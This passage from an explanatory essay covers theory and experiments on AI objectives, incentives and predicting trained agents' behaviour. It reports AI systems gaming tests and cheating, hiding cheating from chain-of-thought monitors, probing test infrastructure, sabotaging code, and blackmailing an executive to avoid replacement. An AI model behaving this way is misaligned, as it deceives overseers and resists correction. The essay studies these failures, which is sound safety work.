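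The proof applies to every incomplete proxy of this kind and every method of optimising it. Choosing the measured attributes more carefully would not help, as long as at least one is missing and can fall far enough. The designer would be safe if the agent could hold the missing attributes constant, because any gain in the proxy would then be a real gain. But it is hard to tell an agent to leave alone many things that nobody has written down.

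### How much information a safe objective needs

The designer could also try to leave nothing out of the objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information that would take in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study what they call consequentialist objectives, which score only the outcome, not the actions that led to it. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, which isn't possible with an objective that scores actions, such as one that rewards imitating a human expert.

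In the model, the designer's true preferences give every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent gets a proxy for these preferences that was fixed before the agent learned about its environment. It then learns exactly what each course of action would lead to and chooses the one with the highest average proxy score.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as any result whose value is below a safety threshold, which lies between two reference values. The higher one, the contemporary value, is the best that an agent can achieve while knowing nothing about the world or anyone's preferences. A robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless because it leaves the world about as it is. The lower one, the primordial value, is the value of the result if a superintelligent robot maximised a randomly chosen objective.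 The robot would rearrange the world to suit that objective, and the result would probably be worth almost nothing to the designer.

A simple version of the model shows where the information requirement comes from. Suppose an agent will work in one of a million warehouses, and the designer must write its objective before anyone knows which. Each warehouse contains a huge number of boxes. One box in 100 is safe and worth 1, and the others are worth 0. The objective scores every box, and the agent opens the highest-scoring box in its warehouse.

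If the scores have nothing to do with safety, the agent opens a safe box 1% of the time. If the designer wants at least 50%, the scores must contain information about the boxes in all million warehouses, because any of them could be the one that matters, and knowing which boxes are safe in one warehouse doesn't tell you which are safe in another.

The general theorem has the same form. Let *v* be the safety threshold and *q* the uninformed baseline, which is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Let *p* be the attainability, the highest chance that a fully informed agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. A proxy that reaches the threshold must contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's preferences:

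(1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*q*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *q*))].

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the bracketed term is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.33. With an attainability of one in a million, the objective needs at least about 2.33 million bits.

### Is that a lot?

By computing standards, 2.33 million bits is very little data, about 290 kilobytes, or the plain text of a short novel. Collecting it by asking people which of two outcomes they prefer would take at least 2.33 million answers, since each provides at most one bit, but a large company could afford a few million answers. The theorem gives only a minimum, so a real objective might need much more. Still, we can't conclude from these numbers alone that safety is out of reach.

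The requirement depends much more on attainability than on the baseline.

| Uninformed baseline | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 9.0 million bits |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 in a billion | 165 billion bits |

Even the last row is only about 21 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues reach far larger figures for an AI agent that maintains a company's software. An outcome in this example is everything the agent will observe in future, including every request, data file and log entry. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of safe outcomes, because any particular one will probably be unattainable. The total would then be millions or billions of terabytes, which would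 be prohibitive.

However, the bracket in the formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long they take to describe. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, about ten bits are enough to single out a safe one, even if describing it in full would take vastly more. For the bracket to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the uninformed baseline would have to be about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. An arbitrary superhuman rearrangement of the world might be that unlikely to leave anything of value, but the size of the log files is not evidence that it is.

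### What if preferences follow patterns?

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one gives no information about the others. It also assumes that the designer's preferences are independent of which outcomes are attainable. Real preferences are highly structured, so someone who knows that a power cut in Leeds is bad can infer that one in York would be bad too.

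Marklund and colleagues prove a second version for outcomes that fall into known, independent groups, where all the outcomes in a group have the same value. The formula is the same, except that *p* is now the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in a given group. If the agent could reach the most accessible group in one environment out of ten, the minimum in the example would fall from 2.33 million bits to 23 bits.

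They doubt this would happen, because similar outcomes are usually about as easy to attain. If every outcome in a group is attainable whenever one of them is, grouping makes no difference. But that assumption seems too strong for broad groups. An agent that runs a power grid can nearly always find some way to keep the power on, even though it can almost never produce one exact sequence of log entries.

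The outcomes in such a broad group also differ in value, which is the harder problem. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that reduces power cuts by loosening the safety limits that trigger automatic shutdowns, then alters the simulator that is supposed to test its code. These changes make a much worse blackout more likely. The designer could forbid this trick after noticing it, but couldn't list all such tricks in advance. How much information a safe objective needs therefore depends on how broad a group can be before it includes outcomes the designer would hate, and nobody has measured that for any real task.

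### Stopping early

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it too far, a result they call Goldilocks' law. The agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed courses of action, and the proxy shifts its choice only slightly towards those with higher scores. For any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy with no more than that amount that an agent can optimise to the right degree and do better than uninformed behaviour.

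Suppose two default plans are worth 0.4 and 0.6, and nobody knows which is which. A random choice gives 0.5 on average. If a crude proxy identifies the better plan 55% of the time, following it raises the average to 0.51. The gain is small but safe, because both plans are harmless. The same proxy could be disastrous if an agent used it to search every possible plan.

The theorem requires that some of the default plans are sometimes better than others, and it shows only that a suitable proxy exists. The proof uses a scaled-down version of true value plus independent noise, so a small push towards higher scores helps on average. A proxy that was wrong in a consistent direction could do harm from the first step. The theorem also provides no way to find the right amount of optimisation. In the website example, the designer would have to stop at 5 without being able to measure diversity or well-being.

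Another way to limit optimisation is to choose at random from the best-scoring options. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal for agents that do this, called quantilizers. An agent that picks at random from the top tenth of options is at most ten times as likely to choose any given option as one that picks at random from all of them, so its expected harm is at most ten times as great. This limit is reassuring only if picking at random from all the options is very safe. Narrowing the choice to the top millionth would make the agent more useful but raise the limit to a million times the harm.

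### Revising the objective

The warehouse example has a factor of a million because the designer must write the objective before anyone knows where the agent will work. If the designer could wait until the agent arrived, the other 999,999 warehouses wouldn't matter, and the minimum would fall from 2.33 million bits to 2.33. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an agent that keeps learning what the designer wants while it works. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the designer could correct the agent during its work, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn from what it observes.

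A designer can keep correcting an outcome-based objective, which is a good reply to the claim that such objectives must end in catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results support this reply. In their website example, the designer regularly checks the site and updates the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources. If revenue and engagement are at 1 and the other two attributes are at 7, the proxy should cover revenue and engagement. When all four are at 5, they matter equally and the designer should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each round improves the site if the program wastes no resources and changes things slowly enough for the designer to keep up. If the program can also hold constant the attributes the proxy leaves out, repeated updates lead to the best possible state.

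These conditions are harder to meet with a more capable agent, which may change a great deal between checks. The designer also has to recognise a bad outcome before it becomes irreversible, and the agent has to let the designer change its objective. An agent may have reason to keep its current objective, as Bostrom and Gallow both argued.

Many present AI systems fall between the two cases. Developers train them for a limited time and then release them with fixed settings. Marklund and colleagues note that such a system isn't explicitly maximising any outcome-based objective once in use, though it may behave as if it were. They leave open when such systems are safe.

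## What can be predicted from a causal diagram or from past behaviour?

A website's designers would rather spot a flaw in a program's objective before switching the program on than correct it after it has done some harm. They often know what affects what on the site, even if they can't say by how much. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) shows what a forecaster can work out from that knowledge alone.

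A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, a utility node for what the agent is trying to maximise, and chance nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow into a decision node means the agent knows the thing at the arrow's start when it chooses. Any other arrow means that one thing directly affects another. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

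### What is worth observing

Suppose a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades, and the program's utility is its accuracy. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grades. Gender affects none of these. The program knows each applicant's school and gender.

To test whether a variable is worth observing, the forecaster draws an arrow from it to the decision and then traces every path from the variable to the utility, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A node the agent already knows blocks any path through it, and the decision counts as known. The exception is a node where two arrows on the path meet, which blocks the path unless the agent knows that node or one of its effects. For example, rain and a sprinkler may be unrelated, but someone who knows that the lawn is wet and the sprinkler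 was off can infer that it rained.

An agent gains nothing by observing a variable if every path from it to the agent's objective is blocked. The school is worth observing because an open path runs from it through education and grade to accuracy. Gender has no open path to accuracy, and race's path is blocked because it runs through the school, which the agent already knows.

The program's predictions will still differ by race, because students of different races tend to go to different schools. The university could prevent this by hiding the school from the program. Race would then become worth observing, so the program would have a reason to use any other input that revealed it.

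### What is worth controlling

An agent could gain by controlling a variable if arrows lead from the variable to the utility after the forecaster deletes any arrows that only bring the agent useless observations. Many variables pass this test even though the agent cannot change them. The agent has a reason to influence a variable through its decision only if arrows lead from the decision to the variable and from the variable to the utility. Everitt and colleagues call such a reason an instrumental control incentive.

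The main example is a system that recommends posts to a user and maximises clicks. It has a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect the user's later opinions, and both the posts and the later opinions affect clicks. The system would gain by controlling the original opinions, but no arrow leads to them from its choice of posts. The later opinions lie on a path from posts to clicks, so the system may have a reason to change them.

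Suppose the system chooses an opening post, and the user then sees one more. Users click on a calm opening post 30% of the time and on an angry one 25% of the time. After a calm post, they click on the next one 30% of the time, but anger raises this to 40%. Over both posts, opening with the angry one brings an average of 0.65 clicks and opening with the calm one brings 0.60, so the system chooses the angry post and makes people angry.

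Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would make with their original opinions. The diagram then has no arrow from the later opinions to the utility. The angry post now scores 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55, and the system chooses the calm one. The system still has an incentive to pick posts that the user likes.

The separate model has to predict what the original user would do, so the designers could train it on users who saw each post on its own. If they trained it on users the system had already made angry, it would learn the 40% figure and the incentive would return.

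Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee that opinions stay the same. If users clicked on the angry opening post 35% of the time, the redesigned system would choose it for those clicks alone and make users angrier as a side effect.

The diagram shows only that an incentive may exist, not how strong it is. If anger raised later clicks from 30% to just 33%, the angry post would bring 0.58 clicks and even the original system would choose the calm one, though the arrows would be the same. Everitt and colleagues prove that without a path there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are, and that with a path there is an incentive for some numbers. A forecaster can therefore rule out an incentive when there is no path, provided the diagram includes every arrow. That is hard to be sure of with a capable agent, which may find a route to its objective that the designer never drew.

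### When the forecaster has only watched

A forecaster may have no diagram of how the agent thinks the world works, only a record of the agent's past actions and their outcomes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what a forecaster can infer from such a record about the agent's choices in a new setting. They assume that the agent chooses whatever is best according to its model of the world, and that the forecaster can observe its utility. They also assume that the agent is fully competent in the old setting, meaning that it is right about the effects of every decision there.

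In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, and its objective is for as many patients as possible to recover. It doesn't see the patients' blood pressure, but the record includes it.

| Share who recover | High blood pressure (40% of patients) | Low blood pressure (60% of patients) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treatment A** | 1/2 | 1/3 | 40% |
| **Treatment B** | all | 1/3 | 60% |

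The system chooses B. Now suppose it moves to a clinic where every patient also takes a second drug, which raises low blood pressure to the high level. It may seem obvious that the system will stick with B, which cured everyone with high blood pressure. But patients with low blood pressure may differ in other ways, such as fitness, and raising their blood pressure won't necessarily make them respond as the others did. The system could hold either of these models:

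| Share who recover | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| **Old clinic, both models** | 40% | 60% |
| **New clinic, Model 1** | 20% | 80% |
| **New clinic, Model 2** | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit the whole record, including the results by blood pressure. A system with Model 1 will choose B in the new clinic, and one with Model 2 will choose A.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new setting if the forecaster can rule out at least one decision because, in every model that fits the record, some other decision is better. They call the agent strongly predictable if the same single decision is best in all those models. With only two possible decisions, ruling one out leaves the other, so the two definitions agree.

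Their first theorem says exactly when a forecaster can rule a decision out. Suppose the change fixes some variable at the value *z*, the agent sees features *c* of the case before it, and utility runs from 0 to 1. For each decision *d*, the record supplies three numbers:

- *p*, the share of cases that had both *c* and *z*;
- *m*, the average utility in those cases;
- *q*, the share of cases in which the variable had some value other than *z*.

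The record shows nothing about how the cases in *q* would turn out after the change. At worst they would all have a utility of 0, and at best a utility of 1. The agent's expected utility from *d* could therefore be as low as

L(*d*) = *pm* / (*p* + *q*)

or as high as

H(*d*) = (*pm* + *q*) / (*p* + *q*).

The forecaster can rule out a decision *e* if and only if L(*d*) > H(*e*) for some other decision *d*, meaning that *d* on the most pessimistic view is still better than *e* on the most optimistic view.

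In the medical example the system sees no other features, so *p* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.6. Treatment A could cure anywhere from 20% to 80% of patients in the new clinic, and B from 40% to 100%. B could therefore be anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than A to 80 points better, so the forecaster can't rule out either treatment.

The forecast would be possible if high blood pressure had been more common in the old clinic. If 90% of patients there had it, and these patients recovered 80% of the time with B and 60% with A, then B would cure at least 72% of patients in the new clinic and A at most 64%. When the agent sees no other features and its decisions don't affect the variable, a forecast is possible only if the new condition held in more than half of the recorded cases. This is true even if one option always worked when the condition held and the other never did.

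A record of competent behaviour in several settings narrows the ranges, but they widen when the change is specified less precisely. If the system's only information is that something about blood pressure has changed, no record can rule out any decision. Even for a move to older patients, 90% of whom are known to have high blood pressure for unknown reasons, the bounds from Bellot and colleagues don't rule out either treatment.

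Some beliefs cannot be inferred from behaviour. One example is whether the system thinks its patients would have done equally well if they had belonged to another ethnic group. Bellot and colleagues prove that every possible record of the system's behaviour is consistent with a belief that the results would have been exactly equal, and also with a belief that they would have been very different.

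The forecast gets worse if the agent's aim differs from the utility in the record, as it may after training. Suppose the system has its own standard of health, which counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients the doctors do. By the system's standard, B could then be up to 64 points worse than A, instead of 40. If the forecaster knows nothing about how the two standards are related, the record is useless.

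### Are a more capable agent's beliefs easier to predict?

The medical system was competent in only one clinic. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) instead studies agents that keep performing well when their environment changes. It proves that such an agent must have learned the causal relationships between the things that affect its utility.

The proof identifies the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the forecaster can watch the medical system in many clinics, where different shares of patients take the second drug, and the system is given each clinic's share. Under Model 1, B is always better. Under Model 2, if a share *r* of patients take the drug, the recovery rates are 0.4 + 0.4*r* for A and 0.6 − 0.2*r* for B, so the system switches to A when *r* passes one third.

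A forecaster who sees the switch at one third can infer how much better the system believes A is for patients on the drug. At that point, B's advantage of 20 points for the two thirds not on the drug must exactly cancel A's advantage for the one third on it, so the system must believe that A is 40 points better for that third. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also uses a choice between two treatments to explain how behaviour can reveal an agent's model if its utility is known.

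Richens and Everitt extend this method to every variable that affects the utility. If the agent chooses optimally after every possible change to each variable and every random mixture of such changes, its choices reveal the whole causal model in almost all cases. Slightly worse choices reveal an approximate model, with errors roughly in proportion to the shortfall. If a doctor moves to a ward where patients have had an unfamiliar treatment and still judges their risks well without retraining, the doctor must understand how the treatment, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

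The theorem covers only decisions that don't change the environment, such as diagnoses. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions that change the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals. It also shows that an agent interested only in the next step can act optimally without learning how likely each action is to lead to each state.

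Greater capability therefore helps a forecaster who knows the facts. An agent that adapts to every change has true beliefs about whatever matters to its objective, so a forecaster who knows the facts about those things also knows what the agent believes. But a forecaster who knows less than the agent, like the chess spectator, can be sure that the agent's beliefs are true without knowing what they are. Watching for switches would reveal those beliefs only if the forecaster could observe the agent in the new conditions, or in mixtures that include them, and the agent's behaviour in those conditions is usually what the forecaster is trying to predict.

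Language models provide some evidence that capability makes behaviour more consistent with beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's beliefs from some of its answers and uses those beliefs to predict its other answers. For example, it predicts a model's decisions from the probabilities the model gives. These predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

A model can also hold a correct belief and fail to act on it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, as it moves around a simple grid with walls, a key and a door. In three of the failures the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

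### Separating aims from errors

When an agent walks into a wall, most people would call it a mistake, but an agent that likes walking into walls would do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is never enough to distinguish such explanations. They split an agent into an objective and a planner, which is whatever turns the objective into actions, including all the agent's skill, biases and blind spots.

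Suppose a chess player loses nearly every game, and the forecaster knows what move she would make in every possible position. All of these explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses her moves |
|---|---|
| To win | With certain systematic mistakes |
| To lose | By the reverse method, which treats every aim as its opposite |
| Nothing | By making these moves whatever she wants |
| To make exactly these moves | By doing what she most wants at each moment |
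| To avoid exactly these moves | By doing what she least wants at each moment |

More games would not help, because the forecaster already knows every move. Objectives are easier to infer when the agent is rational. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even an expert's choices do not fully determine the objective, because the expert would act the same way if the objective also included a bonus for reaching some state and later penalties that cancelled it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching a rational agent in enough different environments can resolve such ambiguities.

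Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several explanations for the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The explanations in the last three rows of the table need little more than a description of the moves. The first explanation also has to specify which moves are mistakes and how bad they are, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer. The second is about as long as the first, because reversing both the aim and the method adds only a few symbols.

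One critic replied that this shows that the true explanation is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than its rivals. An explanation in which she makes these moves regardless of what she wants must still describe the moves, and the shortest way to do so might be to say that she wants to win and has certain blind spots. The true explanation would then be the simplest. The critic added that, by the same reasoning, physicists could not separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions, which they seem able to do.

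This is a good reply to the claim about the last three rows, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture. It is less useful for distinguishing wanting to win from wanting to lose, because those explanations differ in length by a few symbols at most, and which is shorter may depend on the programming language.

People nevertheless agree fairly well about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation, for example that someone who enters a chess tournament is probably trying to win. Dennett's intentional stance depends on one such assumption, that the agent is mostly rational. With a few assumptions like these, a forecaster may be able to learn the rest from behaviour. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), programs observed simulated language-model agents and correctly identified the agents' motivations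 98% to 100% of the time. But the agents' profiles came from a limited set, so the programs did not have to consider every possible combination of aim and error.

If the chess player never changes, the forecaster doesn't need to know what she wants, since every row of the table gives the same forecast. The forecasts differ once her skill changes. After a year of good lessons, a player who wants to win will win more often, while one who wants to lose will find quicker ways to do it. Anyone predicting a more capable successor from a weak agent's record therefore has to decide which of the weak agent's actions were mistakes.

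## How well do incentives predict the behaviour of trained AI systems?

The designers of an AI system know what it was rewarded for, because they chose the reward, whereas nobody knows this about the chess player. But the trained system may still pursue something else. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. The program learned to run to the right, and when the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of a system that behaves correctly for the wrong reason.

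### What a reward does

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score called the reward, and adjusts its internal settings so that actions followed by high scores become more likely. Suppose a program goes right with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)),

where θ is a setting that starts at 0. When the program goes right and receives a reward *R*, a standard rule adds *R*(1 − *P*) to θ. With a reward of 1 each time, the chance of going right rises from 50% to 62% after one success and 71% after two.

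The reward is a number that determines how much training adjusts the program, and the program needs no information about it. As long as the coin is on the right, going right and going to the coin earn the same rewards, so the rewards don't determine which one the program learns.

Turner (2022), who also led the work on power-seeking theorems, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that systems trained with rewards will not usually come to want reward for its own sake. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Suppose someone trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. Each press strengthens the computations the robot was running at the time, such as those for recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out what the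 button does, but it has only learned to care about rubbish, so it has no reason to seize the button.

Turner later limited the argument to methods that adjust behaviour directly, as in the formula. The argument is convincing for a robot that never thought about the button during training. But a language model has been trained on a lot of text about how developers train and grade AI systems, and may think about the grader while it works. If those thoughts lead to higher scores, training will strengthen them too.

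### Which motives survive training?

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts from the fact that training selects behaviour. A forecaster should therefore expect motives that lead to high-scoring behaviour, and several very different motives can do so. Suppose developers train a system to write programs and reward it when a program passes a set of tests. The system might want to write good programs, or it might want to pass tests. It might also have some unrelated long-term aim and pass the tests because it expects that to help it achieve the aim later.

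If 5% of the tests used to train a coding system wrongly reject correct programs, a system whose objective is to write good programs will pass 95% of the time, while one whose objective is only to pass can find tricks to pass the rest. Training then favours the second objective. The developers can remove this pressure by repairing the tests, but both systems will then pass every time, and the developers will no longer be able to tell them apart by their scores.

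Training on many different tasks may also make a system more likely to focus on the grader. Training reinforces a trick that works on one task in a hundred only on that task, whereas working out what the grader rewards helps on all hundred. *Physics of RL* gives a simple mathematical model of this effect, which depends on lessons from one task carrying over to the others.

Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that two systems can behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. It also acknowledges that the original model leaves out what happens when a system reflects on its own motives. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that motives may change during use, for example because copies of a system influence one another.

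One way to tell whether a system seeks reward or only cares about the task is to change what it believes its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues do this by training copies of a model on documents that give them contrasting beliefs about the grader. A copy that only cares about the task should behave the same under either belief, while one that seeks reward should do what it believes the grader rewards.

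### A forecast that held

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search this text for signs of cheating. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it. It keeps the shortcut's reward only if it takes the shortcut without mentioning it, so a forecaster who knows only these incentives would expect more silent cheating.

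*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, tested the effect of training a model on programming tasks against a monitor that read its reasoning. A little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved, but with too much, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

Google saw the same pattern in a small training run that penalised what a model wrote in its reasoning. The run was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

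| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| **Words about cheating in the written reasoning** | fell by 61% |
| **Features of the solutions that suggest cheating** | rose by 26% |
| **Share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention** | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model's reasoning mentioned cheating much less, but the model seems to have cheated more. If the second row is a fair guide to the amount of cheating, for every 100 cases at the start there were 126 at the end. Cases where the reasoning didn't mention the cheating rose from about 11 to 46, while cases where it did fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

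The incentive predicted the direction of the change but not its size. Nearly two thirds of the cheating was still open at the end, although hiding it would have avoided the penalty.

### The same loopholes, very different rates

A direct way to test how much incentives explain is to give many models the same opportunity to cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, does this with 25 scenarios and 20 models. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in shared file storage, and the easy way is to delete something another team is using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results for models that the tracker's summary page leaves out.

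| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 0.8% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | 4.1% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | 8.0% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 14.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Hydrogen** | 18.6% |
| **Grok 4.7** | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 62.8% |

The individual figures are rough, because Gray Swan ran each version of a scenario only five times. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. But errors of that size can't explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Someone who knew every detail of the scenarios and nothing about the models could have predicted that some models would cheat, but not which ones.

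The comparison holds constant the incentives in the test, but not those in training. GPT-6.2 Astra's developers may have closed more loopholes during training or punished cheating more reliably. If so, incentives still explain the result, but they are the incentives in training. Outsiders seldom know enough about a developer's training to check this. Knowing who developed a model doesn't help much either, since Google made both Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon.

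Low rates may not carry over to other tasks either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges and checked each of the 1,518 attempts. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. All but one model cheated. A stern warning that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more when told not to.

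The warning also changed how the models cheated. They searched the web less, and more of the remaining cheating involved probing the systems that ran the test. The spectrum bidders adapted similarly and could still retaliate after the FCC stopped them from choosing the last digits of their bids.

### Lessons that carry over

Training can also change how a model behaves in situations that the training never covered. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after GPT-4.1 was trained on examples of cheating that did little harm, its rate of successful cheating on tasks where cheating would do serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, which probably made it easier for the cheating to generalise.

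In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as its incentives would suggest. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and tried to sabotage the code for the researchers' own project, although nobody had rewarded it for either.

IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable almost eliminated its blatant misbehaviour elsewhere. The model could earn the same reward for the same trick with or without this permission, but it learned something different when the trick no longer broke a rule. This is strong evidence that rewards alone don't determine how a trained system behaves.

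Anthropic's *The persona selection model* suggests an explanation. A language model first learns to imitate the many kinds of people and characters in its training text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. A character who cheats when cheating is forbidden is probably dishonest in other ways, but one who uses a permitted trick isn't necessarily.

Good behaviour can spread in the same way. In the Anthropic study *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to give people sound advice about ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a set of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although the training was about other people's decisions. Training on documents about Anthropic's statement of principles for Claude also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training directly on cases like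 those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so how closely the training matched the test was a poor guide to which method would work best.

### Do more capable models have more coherent aims?

An agent's behaviour is easier to predict from its aims if those aims are consistent. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving an endangered species. They found that a single utility function fitted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest models. More capable models were also more opposed to future changes to their values, which fits the idea that agents tend to protect their current goals.

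Forcing a model to choose can make it appear to have a preference when it has none. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2025 that the study's estimates of how GPT-4o values lives in different countries depended heavily on whether the model could give a neutral answer. Consistent answers also don't show that a model will act on them. The model that walked into a wall had correctly reported that the wall was there.

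Tom Everitt and colleagues tested models' actions in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They measured how well models could do each part of a task, calculated how well a model using those abilities fully would do on the whole task, and compared this with its actual performance. Most models fell short, even when the instructions urged them to try harder. This seems a better test than a questionnaire, but it measures how hard a model pursues an aim someone gave it, not whether it has aims of its own.

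*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from either behaviour or a model's internal workings. Armstrong and Mindermann's chess player example supports the claim about behaviour. A forecaster can still ask whether assuming a particular aim improves predictions on new tasks, which is all that Dennett's intentional stance requires.

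### Errors like noise, or errors with a purpose?

If a capable system fails, it may be steadily pursuing the wrong thing, or it may be doing something different each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, separates the two by giving a model the same problem many times. Bias is the part of the error that remains after averaging the attempts, and variance comes from the differences between attempts. The paper calls the share of the error due to variance "incoherence":

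incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy problems, but on hard problems they were often equally coherent or less so. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

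Noise can make up a larger share of a model's error even when there is less of it. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a larger one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1. Incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, although the larger model has both less bias and less variance. Users can also reduce the noise by running a model several times and combining the answers, as the paper found.

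The larger problem is that most of the tests were questions with correct answers. A model that gives random answers to hard physics questions might still try very consistently to pass tests. The results make it less likely that every failure of a capable model serves a hidden aim, but they aren't evidence against particular aims that training has rewarded many times.

### Do models seek instrumental goals?

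According to the theorems on instrumental goals, agents with many different aims would avoid being shut down. In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models in a fictional company where each model could read and send emails. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

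The scenario left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and some of them may have recognised it as a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it wrote that the situation seemed real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was probably in a test. This suggests that tests can make a model look safer than it is. But the researchers grouped runs by what the model wrote and didn't control what it believed, so the comparison doesn't prove that its belief caused the difference.

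These models are now old, but the problem persists. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. A wish to survive doesn't obviously explain these varied failures.

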